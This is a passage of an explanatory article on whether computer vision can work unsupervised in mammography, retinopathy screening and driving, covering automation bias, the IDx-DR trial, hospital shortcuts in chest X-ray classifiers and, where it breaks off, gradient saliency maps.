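# What computer vision needs before it works unsupervised in medical imaging and driving

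## What unsupervised use means and what the human supervisor was doing

Computer vision extracts information from images, such as whether a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) shows a suspicious mass or where the pedestrians are in the view from a car's windscreen. Most present-day systems are neural networks, programs that learn from large numbers of example images instead of following rules written by an engineer. They became widely used after 2012, when a network called AlexNet did far better than any earlier method on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Developers have since put them into medical devices and vehicles, where an error can injure or kill. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) traces this history and lists both diagnostic imaging and collision avoidance among safety-critical systems.

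In most of these uses, a person still checks what the software does. A radiologist, the doctor who interprets medical images, looks at the same scan, or a driver watches the same road. Unsupervised use means that no person checks each output before it takes effect. For example, a woman receives a letter with a normal result, or a car continues at 60 mph, based only on the software's output. The use still counts as unsupervised if staff audit last month's results or watch a fleet of cars from a control room, because nobody checks each output in time to stop it.

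Machine-learning researchers use "supervised" and "unsupervised" in an unrelated sense, to describe how a model learns. In supervised learning, every training image has a label, such as "pedestrian", while in unsupervised learning the algorithm looks for patterns in unlabelled data. A network trained by supervised learning on labelled mammograms is still in unsupervised use once a clinic stops checking its outputs.

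### How much the software does alone

Imaging software differs in how much of the reading it leaves to the radiologist. Vara, a Berlin company that sells breast-screening software, describes three levels in an account of its own product. Computer-aided detection (CADe), which companies have sold since the early 2000s, marks regions worth a look without rating them, and it has tended to mark too many. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx), which spread with the rise of neural networks about a decade ago, also rates how suspicious each finding is. Autonomous software reports a case in place of the radiologist. Vara has a commercial interest in where the line between CADx and autonomous software is drawn, but the line does match a change in practice, because with CADe and CADx a radiologist still reads every image. A program may also be unsupervised for only some patients, reporting the clearly normal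 mammograms by itself and passing the rest to doctors.

In driving, the usual scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation on any road a human could manage). At Level 2 the car controls both steering and speed while the driver monitors the road. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of traffic jam assist, which keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance in slow motorway traffic. At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task within set limits, but a person in the seat must take over when it issues a request. At Level 4 it performs the whole task even if nobody responds to such a request. Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* describes the same difference in SAE's older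 wording. Unsupervised driving therefore begins at Level 3, though the system depends on a person in reserve until Level 4.

The SAE levels describe the role designers expect each party to play, not what people actually do. Under the standard, a driver who neglects to monitor the road still has the role of driver. So a "Level 2" label on a car means that somebody should be watching the road, but finding out whether anybody is watching requires observation.

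### What a claim of safety has to specify

Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and 10 have cancer. Software that flags 9 of the 10 has a sensitivity of 90%, the share of diseased cases that a test flags. If it clears 891 of the 990 healthy women, its specificity, the share of healthy cases that a test clears, is also 90%. Both figures depend on the operating point, the score threshold at which the software's decision changes. A mammography tool might score each region of the breast from 0 to 100 and prompt the radiologist at 10 or above. Raising the threshold to 30 would make the same network produce fewer false alarms but miss more cancers. A sensitivity figure therefore means little without the threshold used and the corresponding specificity.

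It also means little outside the conditions of the test. For a medical device, those conditions are called the intended use, which covers the patients, images, equipment and decision for which a regulator has authorised it. A clinic goes outside the intended use if it takes software authorised for routine screening and runs it on a woman who has found a lump. For a vehicle, the equivalent is the operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its designers built it for. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide from Newly Possible, gives the examples of one feature for motorway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather.

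Fallback is what happens when the system does not make a decision or someone switches it off. SAE International (2016) treated it as a separate ability from driving. A Level 3 car may drive well in the conditions it was designed for but be unable to reach a safe state after a fault, so it needs a person ready to take over. In imaging, fallback usually means that a doctor reads the scan.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a driverless shuttle, it might list every hazard on one fixed route, give the test results for each, and describe what the shuttle does when a sensor fails. The National Academies describe safety as risk below the level that society will tolerate in a given context, so a safety case always involves a comparison. For unsupervised systems, the natural comparison is with the same software checked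 by a human.

### What removing the supervisor costs

When a person checks the software, harm from a missed cancer or a missed obstacle needs two failures in a row:

P(harmful miss) = P(model misses) × P(human misses, given that the model missed)

The relevant figure is how often the human supervisor fails in the cases where the model has failed, which may be far from the supervisor's average failure rate.

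Suppose a model misses 100 of 1,000 cancers, and a radiologist reading alone would also miss 10%. If their errors are independent, the radiologist catches 90 of the 100 cancers the model missed, and both miss the other 10. If the radiologist often defers to the model, both might miss 60.

| Invented example, 1,000 cancers | Model misses | Human misses, given that the model missed | Harmful misses |
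|---|---|---|---|
| Human check, independent errors | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Human check, human often defers | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| No human check | 100 | 100% | 100 |

If the radiologist's errors are independent of the model's, removing the radiologist multiplies harmful misses by ten, and the model would have to cut its own miss rate from 10% to 1% to work alone without increasing harmful misses. Removing the deferring radiologist increases harmful misses by two-thirds, and a model miss rate of 6% would be enough to prevent that increase. How robust the model must be therefore depends heavily on how good the supervisor was. A poor supervisor sets a lower standard for the model to match, but that is a weak argument for removing supervision and may equally be a reason to improve it.

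Errors can also coincide when the person doesn't defer to the model, because a faint tumour in dense tissue is hard for both to detect. The formula assumes that the person acts on everything the model flags, and it leaves out false alarms, which a human check also filters. It applies to driving with little change, where the two errors are the system failing to detect a stationary car ahead and the driver then failing to brake.

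### Radiologists who follow the software

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard grading of breast images. Every mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

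Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced ones.

These drops are startling, but they shouldn't be taken entirely at face value. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures to clinical practice because the AI was a simulation with an error rate of 12 in 40. Wrong categories also include more than missed cancers, since some of the false suggestions were too high. And because every mammogram came with a suggestion, the experiment has no unaided reading of the same images for comparison.

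*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with a commercial product. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and read the same 60 again six weeks later with it. In the 14 cases where the software had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. This comes close to measuring the formula's second factor directly, at roughly 29% without the software and 61% with it.

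Readers also fixated on fewer points per second in those cases, 0.44 against 0.47. That change looks small beside the fall in sensitivity, so less searching may be only part of the reason. False alarms did no such damage, and specificity rose from 21% to 39% where the software had flagged a healthy breast. A missing prompt seems more dangerous than a wrong one, so the obvious remedy is a lower operating point, which would produce more prompts. But prompts slow readers down. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a median of 34 seconds for cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds for cases with none.

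Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that this was a pilot with one vendor's software and readers who had little experience of using AI. All the readers worked without AI first, so practice or memory could have shifted some results. In another experiment, described in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. False AI findings cut the number of readings that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30, while the number for very experienced readers stayed at 19 of 30. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports that, over 150 examinations, readers distinguished cancer from healthy cases better on average with AI support. That is compatible with the Taib result, because software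 can help readers overall and still weaken them in the cases where it fails, which are the cases a supervisor is there to catch.

### Drivers who stop watching

The evidence from cars concerns attention more than missed hazards. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, followed 29 volunteers who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist feature, a Level 2 system, holds the lane and the distance to the car ahead. In the last two weeks the volunteers had higher odds of visual-manual distraction (eating, grooming, handling a phone) or of driving with both hands off the wheel when they used Pilot Assist than when they drove unaided. Two of the three groups got worse as the month went on. The third, which the researchers had recruited from people who drive a lot on motorways, was inattentive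 from the start: its members were distracted more than 30% of the time with the feature on, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body.)

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also studied 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car estimated attention from the turning force on the steering wheel and issued 3,858 warnings. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the rate at which they escalated to stronger alarms fell by 64%. The drivers had learned the timing of the alerts and nudged the wheel to silence the reminders. Around the alerts, they looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often than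 before.

Both samples are small, the cars date from 2017 and 2020, and IIHS concedes that the effect on safety is hard to measure. Better monitoring may help. VDA's *FAT Schriftenreihe 369*, research from the German car industry, found that drivers using hands-free Level 2 systems watched the road at least as much as drivers using hands-on ones, and it credits gaze monitoring with keeping them involved. However, it compares two kinds of automation, and the American studies found that drivers using hands-on Level 2 systems were distracted.

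Sometimes both factors in the formula fail together. The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers collisions in San Antonio and Philadelphia in which a Ford with BlueCruise engaged struck stationary vehicles at highway speed. CNN (2026) reported that neither the driver nor the automation braked or steered away in either crash, and that the driver-monitoring systems had missed glances away from the road. The Philadelphia driver is not representative of drivers in general, because NTSB attributed that crash to alcohol impairment as well as to distraction stemming from overreliance on the system, and the car was travelling about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone.

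### What has to take the supervisor's place

Without a supervisor, the second factor in the formula is 1, and the model's own miss rate is the whole risk. Robustness is how well that rate holds when inputs differ from the training data. They can differ in three ways, each of which needs separate evidence. Natural degradation makes the image worse, as when a patient moves and the scan blurs, or fog hides the lane markings. Distribution shift can occur even when the image is sharp. For example, a hospital buys a new machine or a screening programme extends its age range, and the images no longer resemble those on which the developer tested the model. In a deliberate attack, somebody alters the input to make the model get it wrong, for instance by putting stickers on a road sign. Because an attacker searches for the model's weakest point, good results in fog are weak evidence that the model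 can withstand an attack.

An attentive supervisor deals with some of this informally. A radiologist who sees blur asks for another image. According to SAE's table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the Level 2 driver decides whether to engage the system. Without that person, the system needs a runtime monitor, a separate check that detects during use when the output shouldn't be relied on. Vara says that its monitoring software tracks equipment changes and cancer detection rates at each site and returns the site to full radiologist reading when they move outside set limits.

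Explanation also changes, because it has different audiences. A user wants help when making a decision. Before release, a developer wants to know whether the model relies on the tumour or on an irrelevant mark that tends to appear with it. After someone is harmed, an investigator wants to reconstruct what went wrong.

The user's case has some experimental support. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which six radiologists in Milan read 200 mammography examinations unaided, then with AI advice, then with advice plus a heatmap of the regions that had influenced the model. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the shifted advice before making their own judgement, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. This difference is suggestive at best, because the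 study had six readers at one hospital and the heatmap session always came last. Pesapane, who led the study, warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that heatmaps show which regions influenced the model but not why, and that they can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

Any benefit from the heatmap depends on a radiologist who looks at it and can overrule the model. Unsupervised deployment removes the radiologist, so explanations have to serve the developer and the investigator. Investigators depend on records from the time of the event, and after the two Ford crashes the NTSB asked for requirements on crash data recording and for better driver monitoring.

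## Diabetic eye screening without a clinician: IDx-DR

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, responds best to treatment before the patient notices anything wrong, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. Fewer than half of American patients keep to the recommended schedule, according to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018). Their paper, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, reports the main trial of IDx-DR, software that lets an ordinary doctor's office check for retinopathy without an eye specialist.

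In April 2018 IDx-DR became the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to work without a clinician reading the image. Its maker has since renamed it LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (2023). It is intended only for adults who have diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and the 2018 authorisation allowed only one model of camera.

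### From photograph to result

A staff member uses a Topcon NW400, a tabletop retinal camera, to take the two required images of each eye. One is centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. The office computer sends all four images to the company's server.

An image-quality algorithm runs first, with separate detectors to check whether the photographs show the right part of the retina and whether focus, colour balance and exposure are good enough. The operator gets the result within seconds and can retake a bad image while the patient is still at the camera. In the trial, operators who failed three times widened the patient's pupils with eyedrops and had three more attempts. If these also failed, the patient got no diagnosis. In its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), the FDA tells clinics to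 retest or refer such patients immediately, because an eye that can't be photographed may have a cataract or advanced retinopathy.

Images that pass go to the diagnostic algorithm, which looks for lesions, or areas of damage. It has detectors for haemorrhages, microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are the earliest visible sign of the disease) and exudates (fatty deposits left by leaking vessels). Most of the detectors are convolutional neural networks, a standard design for images, and the developers trained them on more than a million small patches of retinal photographs. The microaneurysm detector uses an older method based on a bank of image features. A separately trained algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into a single disease level.

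The system then compares that level with a fixed threshold and gives one of two results: a referral to an eye care professional for "more than mild" retinopathy, or a negative result with advice to rescreen in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). "More than mild" means that at least one eye has retinopathy at level 35 or higher on the ETDRS scale, the standard research scale, or has diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

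### What the lesion detectors explain

IDx-DR is partly explainable by design because it detects features a doctor would recognise, such as haemorrhages, before it produces a diagnosis. Many image classifiers go from pixels to a diagnosis without such a step. A developer can test IDx-DR's haemorrhage detector on haemorrhages alone and repair it without guessing what the rest of the system has learned. The FDA's summary mentions the system's focus on disease features that matter to a retina specialist.

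Abràmoff and colleagues also claim that overlapping detectors should make the system less sensitive to small changes in the image, and that the risk of bias should be lower because a haemorrhage is a sign of disease in a patient of any ethnicity. The trial found no significant effect of sex, race or ethnicity on sensitivity, but it included only 198 people with the disease, so it could easily have missed a modest difference between groups.

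The design also makes some errors easier to trace. Specificity was higher in people over 65, and the paper suggests that a reflective membrane, more common in younger eyes, can be mistaken for exudates. The trial didn't test this explanation, but a developer could by checking whether the exudate detector responds to the membrane.

A flat photograph doesn't show how thick the retina is, so the swelling in macular oedema may leave little for the detectors to find if there are no exudates. Thickness scans showed swelling at the very centre of the retina in 19 participants. Expert readers recognised 6 of these cases from photographs, while IDx-DR referred 16. The software may have referred many of them because of other lesions, and it gives only one result per patient, so a correct referral is weak evidence that it recognised the oedema.

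Lesion detectors make referrals easier to explain than misses. If the system refers a healthy patient, a developer can look for the spot that set off a detector, but if it clears a diseased patient, the detectors may have found nothing, as they would in a healthy eye. The system also learns from training data how to combine the detectors' outputs, so a list of lesion types doesn't show how much each lesion counted. These limits are serious in unsupervised use because nobody is there to catch a missed case.

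### The trial in primary care

The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites in the United States between January and July 2017. The camera operators, who had never photographed an eye, received four hours of training. IDx, the company Abràmoff founded, paid for the study, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the study ended.

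The reference standard was demanding. During the same visit, a certified photographer used a different camera to take stereo images that covered more than twice as much of the retina as IDx-DR's photographs. The photographer also took optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which measure retinal thickness. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the stereo images by majority vote without seeing the software's output. IDx-DR could therefore be marked wrong for missing disease that its own photographs didn't show. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test, where experts graded the same images as the software.

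Of the 900 people, 892 completed the procedures. The reading centre couldn't provide a complete grading for 40 of them, and the software rejected the images of another 33, which left 819 for the main analysis.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |
| Imageability (share of graded patients who got a diagnosis) | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% |

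The researchers had agreed with the FDA beforehand on endpoints of sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 82.5%. Both estimates exceeded these endpoints. However, the statistical test used lower thresholds, checking only whether the trial could rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%, so the trial doesn't establish that the true sensitivity is above 85%. If the software had been wrong about all 40 people without a complete grading, sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

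The specificity figure is corrected for a change in recruitment. Partway through the study, the researchers began seeking out people with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough cases, which could have made the healthy group unusual. The uncorrected specificity is 89.5% (556 of 621 people).

Scaled up from the uncorrected counts, the results for 1,000 patients with readable images would be as follows.

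| Per 1,000 patients with readable images | Referred | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 211 | 31 | 242 |
| No or mild retinopathy | 79 | 679 | 758 |

Of every 1,000 patients screened, about 31 would wrongly receive a negative result and 79 would see a specialist unnecessarily (about 70 with the corrected specificity). The paper states the prevalence as 23.8%, though 198 of 819 is 24.2%, but the difference hardly changes these counts. The extra recruitment affects them more. Among the 500 people who joined without it, 97 had the disease, and at that prevalence the software would miss roughly 25 patients per 1,000.

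Most of the missed cases were relatively mild. The software detected everyone at level 43 or above, including all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. It missed one of the 29 people whose photographs showed significant oedema. The other 24 missed cases must therefore have been at level 35, the lowest grade that counts as "more than mild". When oedema found by OCT is included, IDx-DR missed 4 of 51 people with vision-threatening disease.

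### Why missing one case in eight was acceptable

One argument for accepting this miss rate is that ophthalmologists (eye doctors) appear to miss more cases. In earlier studies, those who examined patients directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard, according to Abràmoff and colleagues. Even at the highest of these rates, they would have missed 65 of the 242 diseased patients in the table, while the software missed 31. The comparison is loose because the doctors examined different patients, and the trial had no group examined by ophthalmologists. Many patients also get no examination at all. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%.

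The FDA also relied on the fact that retinopathy usually progresses slowly. A patient whom the software misses this year can be tested again before losing sight, so later screening can catch some of the cases that a second reader would otherwise catch on the day.

The software's errors are probably not independent from year to year. If they were, a miss rate of one in eight would fall to one in 64 after two tests. In a separate study of repeatability, operators photographed 24 people 10 times each, and 23 of them received the same result every time the software gave one. That consistency is desirable in a diagnostic device, but it suggests that the software would miss an unchanged eye again. If the patient comes back, rescreening helps mainly because the disease has had a year to become more visible.

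According to the FDA's summary, as Innolitics reproduces it, patients should still make their usual visits to an eye care professional, who may find what the software missed. Many patients don't make these visits reliably, which weakens the safeguard and is also the main argument for the device.

 

IDx-DR looks only for retinopathy, so it can miss other eye diseases. It didn't flag 6 trial participants with an enlarged optic cup, the hollow at the centre of the optic disc, and the researchers estimate that about two of them had some form of glaucoma. A specialist examining the same eyes might have noticed the enlargement. The device therefore carries a warning that patients should not rely on it for any other disease.

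### Rejected images in Thai clinics

How well Google's retinal software worked outside the laboratory depended heavily on the clinic. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the software at 11 clinics in Thailand. The country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and patients could wait 10 weeks for a specialist to read their photographs. The software was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle give a result within 10 minutes.

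Google's software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections delayed the remaining images, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in the first two hours.

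IDx-DR's trial had fewer rejections partly because its operators could keep trying. Only 64.7% of participants had four acceptable photographs at the first attempt, and 23.6% needed eyedrops. Retakes also helped in *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum* (2021), where software called DeepDR classified 28.7% of first images from 1,294 older people as low quality, and 71.6% of the retakes were adequate. But the Thai nurses didn't have time for retakes.

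A quality check is a simple runtime monitor whose fallback is referral. It makes the software safer only if someone examines the patients whose images it rejects. In the IDx-DR trial, 10 of the 33 people with rejected images had more than mild retinopathy, a share at least as high as among the other participants. If each rejection counts as a referral, the trial's uncorrected sensitivity rises slightly, from 87.4% to 88.0%, while specificity falls from 89.5% to 86.3%. A clinic where the check rejected images from 200 of every 1,000 patients would have to send those 200 to a specialist, in addition to any patients referred because of the software's diagnosis.

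*Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (2024) compared IDx-DR with another program on 758 patients, but included only patients whose images IDx-DR had accepted. Its accuracy figures therefore don't measure how many people a clinic would have failed to photograph well enough for IDx-DR.

Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that Google's team responded by having eye specialists review rejected images alongside the patient's records, instead of referring those patients automatically. In a later study of 7,651 Thai patients, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the system identified vision-threatening retinopathy with 94.7% accuracy. Specialists still checked every image as a safety measure, so the study is good evidence of how the software performs in working clinics but not of how it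 would perform unsupervised.

### Handheld cameras and newer systems

Tabletop cameras are expensive and take up space, so developers have moved to handheld ones, which usually photograph less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of IDx-DR adapted to a handheld camera that takes one image per eye. Among 567 people with usable results, sensitivity was 81.5% and specificity 82.2%, both lower than with the tabletop camera.

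The software missed 14 of 60 eyes with vision-threatening disease, mostly because the lesions lay outside the photograph, where neither a better lesion detector nor a better explanation could have revealed them. Reading-centre experts who saw only the handheld images missed the same 14 eyes and 9 more. The software's sensitivity per eye was 97.3% when measured against those experts, but 79.6% when measured against the wide stereo photographs and OCT.

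The paper justifies the handheld version's lower sensitivity by considering the whole population. The tabletop version's sensitivity is 87.2% and the handheld version's is 81.5%, a ratio of 1.07, so the handheld version would find more cases overall if it reached at least 7% more patients. That increase would be easy to reach if clinics adopt the cheaper camera in large numbers. The calculation is less reassuring for a patient who could have had the tabletop test but gets a false negative from the handheld one.

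AEYE-DS, a competing system, has better published figures than IDx-DR. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials that used one image per eye.

| AEYE-DS trial | Camera | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEYE-1 | Tabletop | 93% (83–97%) | 91% (88–94%) |
| AEYE-2 | Handheld | 92% (79–97%) | 94% (90–96%) |
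| AEYE-3 | Handheld | 93% (80–97%) | 89% (85–92%) |

The software could read the images of about 99% of participants, and roughly nine in ten needed no eyedrops. Most of the paper's authors work for the manufacturer, and they present the system as more accurate than IDx-DR, but the evidence for that is thin. In AEYE-1 the system detected 53 of 57 diseased people, and the confidence interval for its sensitivity overlaps with IDx-DR's. The total of more than 1,200 patients counts the 317 people in AEYE-2 twice, since they had all taken part in AEYE-1. The paper appeared in August 2026, but the researchers enrolled participants between 2020 and 2023, under protocols that allowed up to six attempts at a photograph. The results don't show how well the system would work with a queue like those in Thailand.

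Use of autonomous screening remains limited. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues estimate that the earlier autonomous systems account for less than 0.1% of American retinopathy screenings, while IDx-DR's maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026). Both figures can be true if each clinic tests few patients with the system.

### Who answers for a missed case

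The same review describes an exceptional arrangement in which the manufacturer, not the clinician, assumes contractual liability for IDx-DR's results. A family doctor who can't interpret a retinal photograph can't check the result, so holding that doctor responsible for a wrong one would make little sense. Liability also gives the company a financial reason to keep clinics from using the device outside its intended use.

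But liability only matters once somebody discovers the error. When the software clears a patient, no clinician looks at the photographs, so a missed case may go unnoticed until the next screening or until the patient's sight deteriorates. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that removing the clinician also deprives the developer of regular feedback. Experts could restore some of it by rereading a sample of stored photographs, but the handheld trial suggests that this wouldn't be enough, because experts missed the same 14 eyes when they had only the software's images. To measure the true miss rate, a company would have to invite some cleared patients back for a full examination.

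## Chest X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital, and tests of their explanations

Most chest X-ray classifiers use a single network that takes in the whole image and returns a score for each disease. Unlike IDx-DR, they have no separate lesion detectors, so their design doesn't show which parts of the image affect the score. Developers usually trust such a network because it does well on test images that weren't used in training. Two experiments, from 2018 and 2020, showed that a network can do this while relying partly on where the image came from. This matters more now that some products report chest X-rays without a radiologist.

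A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid link to the disease. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that prints "PORTABLE" in the corner of the image. Many of those patients have pneumonia, so a network can raise its accuracy by detecting the word. It would then give a healthy patient who was X-rayed in bed too high a score for pneumonia.

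Both experiments report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Because the AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, it doesn't show how many diseased patients a clinic would miss at the threshold it uses.

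### Pneumonia scores that depended on the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a standard convolutional network on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested each version on new patients from those two hospitals and on all the Indiana images.

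| Training images | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both combined | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network that scored 0.931 on the two hospitals' patients combined scored only 0.733 on NIH patients and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients, about the same as networks trained at each hospital alone. The improvement came from comparisons between the hospitals rather than from having more data. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a model can raise its combined score a lot by scoring every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Zech and colleagues tested a model that did only this, without using the images, and it reached 0.861.

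With the threshold set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, the network trained on both hospitals had a specificity of 71% on the combined test images but only 23% in Indiana. A clinic there would have had to follow up more than three-quarters of the people without pneumonia.

Accuracy fell less consistently at new hospitals than later summaries sometimes suggest. Only three of the five comparisons showed a significant drop, and the networks trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital where they were trained. Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases, so the experiment could have missed a real drop there. Of the three networks, the one trained on data from both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana. Pooling the data may well have improved the network, but it made the internal test a poor guide to its accuracy at other hospitals.

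Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. A metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right was a strong clue. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would not have removed the shortcut.

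The problem also arose inside a single hospital. A network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency department images without error in 6,254 tests. When the researchers later looked through the images, they found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that one machine's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model built for Mount Sinai alone could have used the type of machine as a clue to pneumonia.

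To test whether the pneumonia network used information about the hospital, the researchers built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and the same total number of pneumonia cases, and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With 5% pneumonia at both, the AUC was 0.739 on the combined test images and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the combined images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. This is the paper's most persuasive result because the researchers controlled the cause. The drops in performance between the original hospitals are harder to interpret, partly because the Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

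### COVID-19 models with near-perfect scores

During 2020 many groups announced networks that could detect COVID-19 from a chest X-ray. Positive images were scarce, so developers often took all the positives from one archive and all the negatives from another. Any consistent difference between the archives, even the lettering on a marker, then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models to find out what they had learned.

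DeGrave and colleagues trained models on each of two datasets and tested them on unseen images from both. As was common, the first dataset took its positives and negatives from different sources, with 408 positive images mostly cropped from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negatives from the NIH. The second, meant to be fairer, had 1,596 positives and 96,270 negatives, all from the Valencia region of Spain.

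DeGrave and colleagues report that the models had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on images from the dataset they were trained on, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other dataset. The models lost about half and 60% of their performance above chance (0.5), respectively. The Spanish data did little to prevent shortcuts. Its negatives came from one hospital and its positives from several, in different periods, and these differences apparently created new shortcuts.

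The network's complexity didn't explain the drop, because smaller networks and a logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, lost accuracy too. The researchers also tested whether the drop arose because the positives taken from publications showed more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, which were labelled using laboratory tests. The gap remained when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek said that changing the network design had a limited effect, while collecting better data had a very sizable one.

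### How a heatmap is computed

A drop in AUC shows that something is wrong but not which feature is responsible. DeGrave and colleagues looked for the feature with saliency maps, which mark the image regions to which a model's output is, by some measure, most sensitive.

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient. The network processes the X-ray and produces a score S for the disease. The software then works backwards through the network's layers to calculate, for each pixel, how fast S would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It takes the size of each result, ignoring the sign, and colours the pixels with the largest values:

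saliency of pixel i = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. The gradient can mislead because it describes only the effect of very small changes. If a marker is so decisive that making it slightly fainter doesn't change the score, the gradient at the marker is close to zero, even though removing the marker completely would change the diagnosis.

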